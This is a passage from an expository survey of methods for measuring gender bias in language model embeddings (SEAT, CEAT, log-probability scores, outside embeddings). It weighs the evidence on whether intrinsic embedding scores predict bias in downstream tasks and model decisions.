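May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. They also warn that an association found with one set of words and sentences may not appear with another.

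### The word's own vector

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but read the vector of the inserted word instead of the sentence vector. They argued that the rest of the sentence can hide the word's associations. The table shows effect sizes for both choices:

| Test | Vector | BERT base | BERT large | GPT | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
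|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career and family | Sentence | −0.74 | −0.57 | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Names, career and family | Word | 0.67 | −0.04 | 1.07 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Science and arts | Sentence | 0.11 | −0.16 | 0.89 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Science and arts | Word | 1.02 | −0.08 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

In the smaller BERT, Tan and Celis found a counter-stereotypical career association with the sentence vector but a stereotypical one with the word vector. In the larger BERT, the word vector showed almost no association. Across 34 gender tests, 32% of the results for the smaller BERT and 12% of those for the larger one were significant in the stereotypical direction, both well above the 1% expected by chance. Some associations were significant only with the word vector and others only with the sentence vector, so Tan and Celis recommend using both.

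A word's vector can also change little with the sentence around it. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and gave it short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The profession's vector often stayed on the male side of a learned gender direction despite the explicit "she". This supports the idea that words carry their usual associations into a template, but it also means that the vector can misrepresent the gender of the person in the sentence.

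### Thousands of natural sentences

A few templates cover only a tiny part of how people use a word. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced them with Reddit comments from 2014. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) randomly picks one comment for each target and attribute word, takes the word's vector from it and calculates WEAT's effect size. It repeats this 10,000 times, which gives a distribution of effect sizes, and combines them in a weighted mean:

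combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ is the variance of the target words' associations in that draw, and σ² is the estimated variance of the effect size between draws. Suppose two draws give effect sizes of 0.2 and 0.8, with V at 0.01 and 0.03 and σ² at 0.09. The weights are 10 and 8.3, so the combined effect size is 0.47, slightly less than the plain average of 0.5.

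The results for the gender tests were:

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Maths and arts | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Science and arts | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

All twelve are statistically significant, including the −0.01, but significance here is little evidence that the associations are strong or general. The standard error is 1/√(Σ vᵢ), so it shrinks as the tester takes more draws. If every weight vᵢ is about 10, 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.003, and an effect of 0.01 is significant. More draws give a more precise average over the comments, but they add no new names or career words. Across all of Guo and Caliskan's tests, five results were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000, although the effect sizes differed by less than 0.1.

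The choice of comments still matters. When Guo and Caliskan used the same comments for all four models, BERT's career effect fell from 0.92 to 0.41. They call such differences small, which is true of most of their other results but not this one.

### Token probabilities

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, did without vectors and used the task that BERT's developers trained it for, filling in blanks. Their log-probability score takes four steps:

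1. Ask the model how likely "he" is in "___ is a programmer".
2. Blank out the profession as well, and ask how likely "he" is in "___ is a ___".
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm. This is the association between "he" and "programmer".
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract.

In symbols:

association(he, programmer) = log [ P(he | "___ is a programmer") / P(he | "___ is a ___") ]

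score(programmer) = association(he, programmer) − association(she, programmer)

The division corrects for any preference the model may have for "he" in all sentences of this form. Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.30 with "programmer" and 0.20 without it, while "she" has a probability of 0.05 with it and 0.10 without it. "Programmer" makes "he" 1.5 times as likely and "she" half as likely, so the score is log (1.5/0.5) = log 3, or about 1.10.

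Kurita and colleagues compared sets of words by calculating an effect size in the same way as WEAT. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that the association replaces cosine similarity. On BERT, this gave significant effects for careers (1.13), maths (0.85) and science (0.96). A cosine test on BERT's vectors gave 0.50, 0.68 and 0.88, none of them significant.

The two tests differ in more than their use of probabilities or cosines. The cosine test of careers used male and female names, while the probability test used words such as "he", "she", "men" and "women". Kurita and colleagues also calculated the probability test's p-value by shuffling the attribute words, whereas the cosine test shuffles the targets. The two effect sizes for science are close, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that probabilities work better.

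Kurita and colleagues also scored job titles and character traits. BERT associated 88.5% of 1,000 well-paid job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she", along with 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Because most items in all three lists were more strongly associated with "he", the score may mostly reflect a general preference for "he" that the division failed to remove.

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) repeated several probability tests of blank-filling models using statistical methods that allow for differences between individual words and sentences. Some effects were small, including one of 0.06 that was still statistically significant.

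### How well the methods agree

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reimplemented these four methods and ran them on five models. OPT and BLOOM were then new generative models, and Husse and Spitz used the smallest version of each. For names with career and family words, the effect sizes were:

| Method | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, sentence vector | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
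| SEAT, word's own vector | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| CEAT | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Log-probability score | – | 1.00 | – | – | – |

May and colleagues had reported −0.38 for ELMo. Husse and Spitz traced the difference to a coding error. The original program passed ELMo each sentence as a string of characters instead of a list of words, so the vectors represented letters. Tan and Celis had reused the code and got similarly low scores. The error probably also explains some strange results for ELMo on tests about race, which May and colleagues had taken as evidence against SEAT's assumptions. It doesn't explain the conflicting p-values for BERT and GPT.

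BERT's results differ between studies for other reasons. On the sentence test of careers, Tan and Celis reported −0.74 and Husse and Spitz reported 1.05 for the same version of BERT. Husse and Spitz suggest that their cleaned set of templates is a likely cause of their differences from earlier work. Studies also use different vectors under the same name. *MABEL* (2022), for example, passes the vector of BERT's start marker through a further layer before running SEAT. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) calls SEAT's behaviour on BERT erratic when the templates contain additional context.

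The near-zero scores for GPT-2 and BLOOM are almost no evidence that these models lack gender associations, because CEAT also found little effect in one of its control tests on them. People almost universally find flowers more pleasant than insects, and a working test should detect this association in any model trained on ordinary text. CEAT found an effect of 0.72 in BERT and 0.70 in OPT, but only 0.10 in GPT-2 and 0.08 in BLOOM.

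SEAT scores also depended on whether the test used names or group terms. When Husse and Spitz replaced the names with words such as "man" and "woman", the score for careers fell from 1.05 to 0.18 in BERT and from 1.29 to 0.39 in OPT. They still recommend group terms for gender tests, because names also carry information about age and ethnicity. In a separate test with occupations, group terms did about as well as names.

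Natural sentences usually gave smaller effects than templates. OPT's SEAT score for careers, for example, was 1.29 with templates and 0.39 with Reddit comments. Husse and Spitz found neither kind of context clearly better, but they recommend the word's own vector over the sentence vector because it gave more significant results and larger effects on average. A method that exaggerates associations would also produce such results, so this preference is reasonable only if the associations are real.

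### Which token and which layer

The generative models behind today's chatbots process text from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it. If a tester uses the vector for "Katie" itself, it is exactly the same in "Katie is here" and "Katie is a person", so the second template adds no information.

Reading direction also matters when a model splits a word into several tokens. OPT reads only from left to right, so the vector for a word's first token cannot contain information about the rest of the word. In the occupations test on OPT, the effect size was 0.13 when Husse and Spitz used the first token of each word and 1.23 when they used the last. For BERT, which reads in both directions, the values were 0.97 and 1.11. Husse and Spitz conclude that the choice of token has no apparent effect, which fits their BERT results better than their OPT results.

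The last token's vector is the obvious choice to represent a whole sentence, because it is the only one that can reflect all of the text. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that averaging over the tokens would mix in vectors that reflect only the beginning of the text. But developers train generative models to predict the next token, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) notes that the last token's vector is therefore not trained to summarise the sentence. The paper describes two remedies. A tester can add a prompt that asks for the sentence's meaning in one word and read the vector at the end of the prompt, or a developer can retrain the model to produce embeddings, sometimes also letting it read in both directions.

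*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* also cites a comparison across 32 embedding tasks in which middle layers often did better than the final one. Gender information may follow the same pattern. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to tell whether a message to Llama 3.2 3B was signed with a male or female name, using the average vector at each of the model's 28 layers. Accuracy peaked at 71.7% in layer 5 and was between 61% and 68% in most other layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these association tests use only the final layer, so they may miss part of what the model encodes about gender.

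*PoolBench* (2026) compared pooling rules on three generative models, using 17 concepts such as hedging and mathematical precision. It measured how well a simple classifier could separate passages with and without each concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best rule scored 0.780, and using the last token scored 0.764. The choice of rule therefore made little difference on average for this task, but SEAT is more demanding because it depends on the exact angles between vectors.

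### Results on newer models

*GRADIEND* (2025) reports SEAT scores with error ranges from repeated resampling. The table compares GPT-2 with an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, one that its developer trained further to follow requests:

| Test | Words for gender | GPT-2 | LLaMA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | Names | 0.27 ± 0.61 | 0.88 ± 0.26 |
| Career and family | Group terms | 0.03 ± 0.47 | 0.21 ± 0.14 |
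| Maths and arts | Group terms | 0.03 ± 0.39 | 1.11 ± 0.37 |
| Maths and arts | Names | 0.14 ± 0.61 | 1.45 ± 0.22 |
| Science and arts | Group terms | −0.07 ± 0.76 | 0.63 ± 0.28 |
| Science and arts | Names | −0.14 ± 0.72 | 1.11 ± 0.26 |

All six LLaMA scores are clearly above zero, so SEAT can detect stereotypical associations in newer generative models. Names again gave higher scores than group terms. The ranges for GPT-2 are so wide that its true scores could be moderately positive or negative, so the table is poor evidence that LLaMA is more biased than GPT-2. The version of LLaMA without instruction tuning scored 1.29 ± 0.19 on careers with names. Its range overlaps slightly with the tuned version's, so tuning may have weakened the association but did not remove it.

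Scores from different studies are often not comparable. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) runs SEAT on the final layer of large language models but leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In a model whose vectors are close together, the undivided difference can be close to zero even when dividing it would give a large effect size.

Other researchers have tested models built to produce embeddings. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) describes a model for matching jobs and skills. SEAT tests showed significant associations between gender and engineering or arts occupations in both this model and the general model it was built from. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) put stereotyped adjectives and verbs into templates such as "This is _" and compared them with male and female words in IndicSBERT, an embedding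 model for Indian languages. The effect size was 0.94 in English and 0.93 in Hindi.

The Hindi result may partly reflect grammar, because many Hindi adjectives and verbs change form with gender. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) studied this problem in Spanish and French, where every noun is masculine or feminine. The Spanish word "luna" (moon), for example, is feminine, and contextual vectors mix its grammatical gender with social associations. Xiao and Li found that near-empty templates gave a cleaner estimate of grammatical gender than Wikipedia sentences. Templates therefore reduce interference from a sentence's topic but leave the grammatical signal in place, so researchers using a translated SEAT could easily mistake grammatical gender for a stereotype.

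Guo and Caliskan could use GPT-3 through its developer's interface in 2020 but could not run CEAT on it because the interface did not return the contextual vectors. Researchers who study chatbots sometimes test a separate embedding model instead. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* did this for the job postings described earlier, and acknowledges that associations in the embedding models are only indirect evidence about the chat models it studied.

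## Whether embedding scores predict what a model does

For most users, an association in a model's vectors matters only if it affects what the model writes or decides. Researchers call bias inside a model intrinsic and bias in the results of using it extrinsic. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that these terms describe where bias occurs, while "implicit" and "explicit" describe how openly it shows. WEAT and SEAT are intrinsic measures, and many studies also count token probabilities as intrinsic.

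Researchers test whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones by measuring both in many models and calculating the correlation. If it is close to 1, a tester can use the embedding score instead of measuring the model's behaviour directly, but if it is close to 0, the score is almost no guide to that behaviour.

### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study that had confirmed such a link for bias, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT. They worked with two kinds of static embedding, word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences in it. Each experiment had four steps:

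1. Train an embedding and calculate its WEAT effect size for careers, maths or science.
2. Train a program for a particular task on top of the embedding, without changing the vectors, and measure the difference in its performance between the genders.
3. Make the embedding more or less biased and repeat both measurements.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of results.

They changed the bias in two ways. The first was to remove sentences from the training text, since removing stereotypical ones, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", reduces the bias and removing ones that contradict stereotypes increases it. The second was to adjust the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" further apart.

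The first task was coreference resolution, or working out who a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, which includes "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Here "he" refers to the physician, and a second version of the sentence uses "she" instead. A program that resolves 80% of the stereotypical versions correctly and 60% of the others has a gap of 20 points. The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where the gap is the difference in performance between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues calculated each gap separately for precision and recall.

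Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held for all tasks and embeddings:

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Moderate positive correlation | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech | No overall correlation | No overall correlation |
| Spanish hate speech | No positive correlation | Negative correlation for precision |

The overall result for English hate speech hid two opposite trends. Higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps in recall when the researchers adjusted the finished vectors, but with smaller gaps when they removed sentences from the training text. Lowering the WEAT score could therefore make the program fairer or less fair, depending on the method.

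The hate speech programs also had no single level of bias for WEAT to predict, because the gender gap depended on the program and the metric. Before any changes, the fastText program's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while the word2vec program's was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men in both programs.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that developers should measure progress in removing bias by testing the finished application, not by using WEAT. They expected the relationship between embedding scores and model behavior to be even less clear in more complex models. But their experiments covered only static embeddings and classification tasks, so they could not show whether embedding scores predict stereotypes in generated text.

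### Comparing existing models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared intrinsic and extrinsic scores across 19 published models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Their intrinsic measures included the log-probability score and CEAT, which applies WEAT to words in natural sentences. For the extrinsic measures, they trained the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech and recorded how often harmless text about each group was wrongly flagged. They also had some of the models complete sentences from BOLD, the Wikipedia collection, and scored the toxicity and sentiment of the completions.

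Cao and colleagues defined bias as the variance of a score across groups. For gender, the correlations were:

| Extrinsic measure | CEAT | CEAT with toxicity words | Log-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| False alarms, hate speech | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

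The middle column shows the results after Cao and colleagues made the definitions more alike. The standard CEAT test uses pleasant and unpleasant words, so it measures something closer to sentiment than toxicity. When they replaced these words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words, the correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

That is the strongest evidence in the study that a vector test can predict generated text. However, it comes from at most 12 models, because the others could not generate suitable text, and one unusual model can strongly affect a correlation in such a small sample. The toxicity words came from the same collection of comments as the false-alarm test, but the correlation with that test was only 0.04, so using similar words was evidently not enough to produce a strong correlation.

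*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle et al., 2022) compared several intrinsic measures of bias, based on vectors or probabilities, in five BERT-type models. It also used extrinsic tests, including WinoBias and BiasInBios. In BiasInBios, a program predicts people's professions from their biographies, and the gap is the difference between men and women in how often the program is right. Many of the intrinsic measures disagreed with each other, and the paper found no tangible evidence that intrinsic bias was related to extrinsic bias.

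With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The strong negative correlation it found between BiasInBios and Tan and Celis's version of SEAT, which uses the word's own vector, is also hard to interpret. Delobelle and colleagues expected a negative sign because higher BiasInBios scores mean more bias. But higher SEAT scores normally mean more bias too, so unless they had reversed the scale, the models with the most biased vectors had the smallest BiasInBios gaps.

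Their advice is similarly mixed. The summary recommends testing applications and avoiding embedding-based measures. The conclusion, however, recommends combining application tests with probability measures and with one embedding-based measure, Tan and Celis's version of SEAT, because it seemed to correlate with at least one extrinsic test. The case for application tests is much stronger than the case for this version of SEAT.

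### Do the tests measure the same bias?

These correlations may be weak because the researchers compared different kinds of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered WEAT and WinoBias a close match because both use words about careers. But WEAT's career list contains words such as "salary" and "office", while WinoBias uses job titles such as "physician" and "secretary". An embedding could associate "office" with men without linking "physician" to "he".

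Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with matched words. For coreference, they ran WEAT on the job titles in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words that were typical of the labelled tweets. They produced 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, more than twice as many data points as in the earlier study. The correlations, which compare the rank order of the embeddings, were:

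| Task and WEAT words | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, matched words | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, standard words | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, matched words | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |

For coreference, this is strong evidence against the claim that vector scores predict nothing. But the matched and standard tests differed both in the words they measured and in the vectors that Katô and Miyao altered. For the matched test, they altered the vectors of job titles, pronouns and similar words. For the standard test, they altered those of WEAT's career, maths, science and arts words and their neighbours. The matched test therefore involved direct changes to the vectors the coreference program relied on, so it is less surprising that both scores moved together. The result shows that changing the association between "physician" and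 "he" can change how a program treats those words. It is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings from different developers.

The matched words did not help much with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the program has to consider more than individual words. In coreference, the program links a job title to a pronoun, which is much closer to what WEAT measures. Katô and Miyao also warn against using WEAT as a substitute for the coreference test. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the program did about 10 points better on stereotypical sentences.

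Using the same dataset for intrinsic and extrinsic measurements can also create a correlation that does not hold on other data. Orgad and colleagues used one dataset for both and found that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took the intrinsic measurement on WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared, and the intrinsic score accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the extrinsic one (r² = 0.025). A tester who needs the application's own data to make a vector score useful may find it easier to test the application.

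### People in the text and people using the system

The extrinsic tests described so far concern people mentioned in a text, but a model can also work better for some users than for others. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that biased associations and unequal performance for users can be completely independent.

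Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, who write short texts. Northerners use "eastern" as a negative word, easterners use "western", westerners use "southern" and southerners use "northern". A program trained on these texts to recognise sentiment learns that all four words are negative. Suppose its developer removes the negative association of "northern" to make the program fairer to northerners. Northerners gain nothing because they never use the word, and the program now misses some negative texts by southerners, who do use it.

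Removing a biased association between a word and a group helps with texts written by that group only if its members use the word more often than other people or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this condition the in-group affinity assumption and cite several studies in which it fails. In one, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Correcting associations with those names would mainly affect texts by young women, even though the names refer to men.

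Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 models using the log-probability score and two versions of WEAT for contextual embeddings. They measured performance by checking how often each model's first choice for a missing word matched the answers given by men and by women, in sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". They report only the sign of each correlation, but its strength can be calculated from their published scores. When the direction of the bias is ignored, the gap in matches between men and women has a correlation of −0.04 with the log-probability score and of 0.19 and −0.03 with the two versions of WEAT.

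This fits the argument, but the data do not rule out a moderate relationship. With 13 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55. The gaps were also at most 1.63 percentage points, so there was little variation to predict. The thought experiment is more convincing, though it shows only that the two kinds of bias can be independent. Cabello and colleagues emphasise that their question differs from that of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. Their results do not show that vector associations are harmless, since a model that treats all users equally well could still write stereotyped stories about women.

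### Measurement error and further training

Random error in either measure also weakens a correlation. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.5 for the vector score and 0.4 for the task score, the expected measured correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.36. A correlation of that size would usually be too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 19 models.

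Vector scores for contextual models seem unreliable. Delobelle and colleagues calculated SEAT scores for 20 random selections of professions in BERT, using one near-empty template at a time. When they used the sentence vector, the selections ranked very differently under some templates, and scores from a few pairs of templates were negatively correlated. Results were more consistent with the word's own vector. A score that changes so much with the template is unlikely to predict a model's behavior on a separate task well.

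The extrinsic measures have problems too, including the sensitivity to sampling settings described earlier. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of completions that a classifier rated as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A low correlation with such a measure does not necessarily mean that the vector test is flawed. Averaging over more prompts and outputs would reduce random error, but it would not correct a classifier that systematically misclassifies text about women.

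Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, could also explain some of the low correlations that Cao and colleagues and Delobelle and colleagues found. It can change a model's vectors or teach the model to rely on other information, so a score from before fine-tuning may no longer apply. It is a weaker explanation for static embeddings, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the vectors fixed while training the task programs. Those programs could still have learned to ignore some of the associations. Fine-tuning cannot explain the weak results for generated text in Cao and colleagues' study, since they did not fine-tune the models for that test.

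Experiments support mismatched definitions more than the other explanations, at least for coreference. Matching the definitions better or reducing noise has not yet produced an embedding score that predicts bias across many tasks.

### Does a vector test need to predict a task?

A defender of vector tests can reply that one task is too narrow a standard, because an association that makes no difference to hate speech detection could still affect stories or job advertisements. Cao and colleagues point out that an extrinsic test measures a whole system, including any later training and the classifier that scores the output, whereas an intrinsic test measures only the model. An intrinsic test can therefore help a developer find where a bias comes from.

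Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept part of this argument. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts, including how stereotypes change over time, because such research studies the associations in the text themselves. Its results can be useful even if no application behaves differently.

But the reply also limits what a vector test can justify. If a developer claims that a lower WEAT score makes a hiring system safer, the score has to predict how the system behaves in hiring. Katô and Miyao note that, unlike with extrinsic tests, it is unclear what harm an intrinsic test captures. Developers can reasonably use vector scores to decide what to test next, but not to certify an application as fair.

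### Instruction-tuned models

Developers now adapt many models through prompts, without further training. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies could not settle whether a pre-trained model's biases carry over to tasks because they measured intrinsic and extrinsic bias with different metrics. Using the same metrics for both, it finds that these biases can carry over when people prompt the model. This supports the idea that mismatched definitions and fine-tuning hid a real relationship between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. However, two tests that share a metric may agree partly because they share its errors, as the results in *Choose Your Lenses* suggest.

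In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested whether reducing intrinsic bias makes decisions fairer, rather than only whether the two are correlated. They asked three instruction-tuned models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". They then trained the models to give the two answers similar probabilities, and used both the original and retrained models to predict people's employment, income and credit risk.

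The effect on the decisions was usually positive but often small. The table shows the average difference in probability between the stereotypical answer and its opposite, and the gap between men and women in the share whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000. For the income predictions, Arzaghi and colleagues had also fine-tuned each model on the task:

| Model | Answer gap, before and after | Income gap, before and after |
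|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 |

In Llama, the answer gap fell by 89%, while the income gap fell by less than 2%. Part of the remaining income gap may reflect a real difference in the data, so a fair program would not necessarily bring it to zero. Fine-tuned models improved in 23 of the 27 comparisons across three tasks and three measures of fairness, but Llama's gap in positive credit predictions rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

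Arzaghi and colleagues also used the models' vectors as input to a simple classifier, without fine-tuning the models on the task. Of the 27 comparisons, 24 improved, and some changes were larger. For example, when the classifier predicted employment from Gemma's vectors, the difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 0.199 to 0.104. A change inside a model can therefore affect later decisions through its vectors. They did not compare these models with ones retrained for another purpose, so some of the improvement may have come from the retraining itself. They also did not calculate WEAT or SEAT scores, so the results are not evidence that those tests would have predicted the improvement.

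*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found little connection between associations and decisions in more recent models, though it studied social class instead of gender. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames. To measure associations, it had each model divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. The models then scored applicants for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the name.

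Gemini rated surnames typical of the elite an average of 62 points higher on status than common surnames, but its decisions showed practically no difference between the two groups. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across all eight, the correlation between the surname-status association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.59 to 0.79, which is very weak evidence either way.

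The near-zero effects on decisions are more informative because they show that a model can have a strong association without acting on it, at least when it has relevant evidence about each applicant. The main test also gave the models explicit weights for that evidence, so a surname had less room to affect the outcome than it would in many real decisions. Abdullah X measured the associations with prompts, so the result does not directly test vector scores.

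The older warning against using vector scores instead of testing applications still holds for instruction-tuned models. The claim that intrinsic and extrinsic bias are unrelated looks too strong, because Arzaghi and colleagues changed one by changing the other. There is no large study that calculates WEAT or SEAT scores for current chat models and compares them with gender gaps in the models' decisions.

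### Do word-list scores predict decisions?

Word lists have an advantage over vector tests because they measure text the model has written. If a model uses more agentic language in reference letters for men, the difference appears in the letters an employer would read. A word-list score is therefore evidence of unequal description even if it doesn't predict what the model does on another task.

The same score may not predict hiring decisions. A model might describe Daniel as "ambitious" and Emily as "supportive" but recommend them equally often. Another might write equally flattering letters for both but choose Daniel for every job, a bias that no trait lexicon would detect.

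No study appears to have directly compared word-list scores for gender with hiring decisions across many models. The closest evidence is indirect. Jung and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with reference letters and found that two tests of the same models' output can disagree, though they did not test decisions. Abdullah X's results similarly suggest that a bias in one kind of answer may not carry over to another.

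A direct test could begin with letters that a model has written for equally qualified men and women. The tester would measure the difference in agentic words, then have the model choose between a man and a woman twice, first with their original letters and then with the letters swapped and the names and pronouns corrected. If the woman does better with the man's letter, the wording affects the decision. If the man is chosen with either letter, the model is responding to his name or gender, which can't be detected by counting words in the letters.

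## Scoring output text with an outside embedding

Testers can't run WEAT or SEAT on a closed model's own vectors because they can't access its hidden states. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for testing associations with prompts instead. Testers who still want to use vectors can score the model's output with an outside embedding (one from another model) or train new vectors on a large sample of the output. Both options work for any model that writes text, but neither measures associations in the model's own vectors.

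### Whose associations the score measures

Suppose a closed model writes stories about nurses, and an outside embedding places "nurse" close to female terms, so the stories get a female-leaning score. The model produced the word, but the association between "nurse" and women comes from the embedding's training text. If the model uses "nurse" equally often for men and women, its stories about men and about women get the same female-leaning score. Only a difference in score between the two sets of stories is evidence about the model.

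A static outside embedding therefore works like a graded lexicon with a score for almost every word. The scores depend on which embedding the tester picks. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* cites a 2019 comparison of embeddings trained on four kinds of text, in which the news embedding had the most gender bias and the biomedical embedding had the least. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tested six commonly used sets of embeddings and found that no single technique fully captured their bias.

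New vectors trained on the output don't have this problem. If "nurse" mostly appears near "she" in a model's stories, the new vectors will reflect that, regardless of how "nurse" is used in other texts. But they reflect only the text the model wrote in response to the tester's prompts, and the model's hidden states may contain associations that never appear in that text.

Some AI companies also sell an embedding service, which returns a vector for any text a customer sends. The service runs a separate model from the company's chatbot, with its own weights. Developers train this model to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, while a chat model learns to predict the next token and follow requests. The service returns one vector per text, whereas a chat model has a hidden state for every token at every layer. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language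 Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as one of twelve embeddings and label it "GPT4". Those vectors can show bias in the embedding model, but not what GPT-4 has encoded.

### The direction from "he" to "she"

To score a whole text, a tester needs a gender score for each word. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose debiasing method came up earlier, proposed one in 2016. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", which gives a direction **g**, and took the cosine similarity between **g** and each word's vector **w**:

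**g** = **she** − **he**

b(w) = cos(**w**, **g**)

A positive score means the word leans female, and a negative score means it leans male. For example, if "she" is (3, 4) and "he" is (4, 3), the invented vectors used earlier for "woman" and "man", then **g** is (−1, 1), with a length of about 1.41. "Nurse" at (0, 2) scores 2 / (2 × 1.41), or about 0.71, and "doctor" at (2, 0) scores about −0.71. A word at (1, 1), equally similar to "she" and "he", scores 0.

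The formula scores one word at a time, so a tester can apply it to any text. But the direction depends on a single pair of words, and anything else that distinguishes "she" from "he" in the training text will affect it.

### Two scores for the same texts

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, scored the same texts with a word list and with this gender direction, so their results show how far the two methods agree. The collection has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, 10,195 of them about professions. To make the profession openings, they took sentences that name a profession in the first eight words and kept the first five words plus the profession, as in "A flight nurse is a registered".

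BERT, GPT-2 and CTRL continued the sentences. CTRL has control codes that set the style of its text, and Dhamala and colleagues used it in three styles, one based on Wikipedia and two on Reddit forums. They also scored the original Wikipedia sentences for comparison. Before scoring, they replaced the name of the profession in each prompt with "XYZ" so that it could not affect the score.

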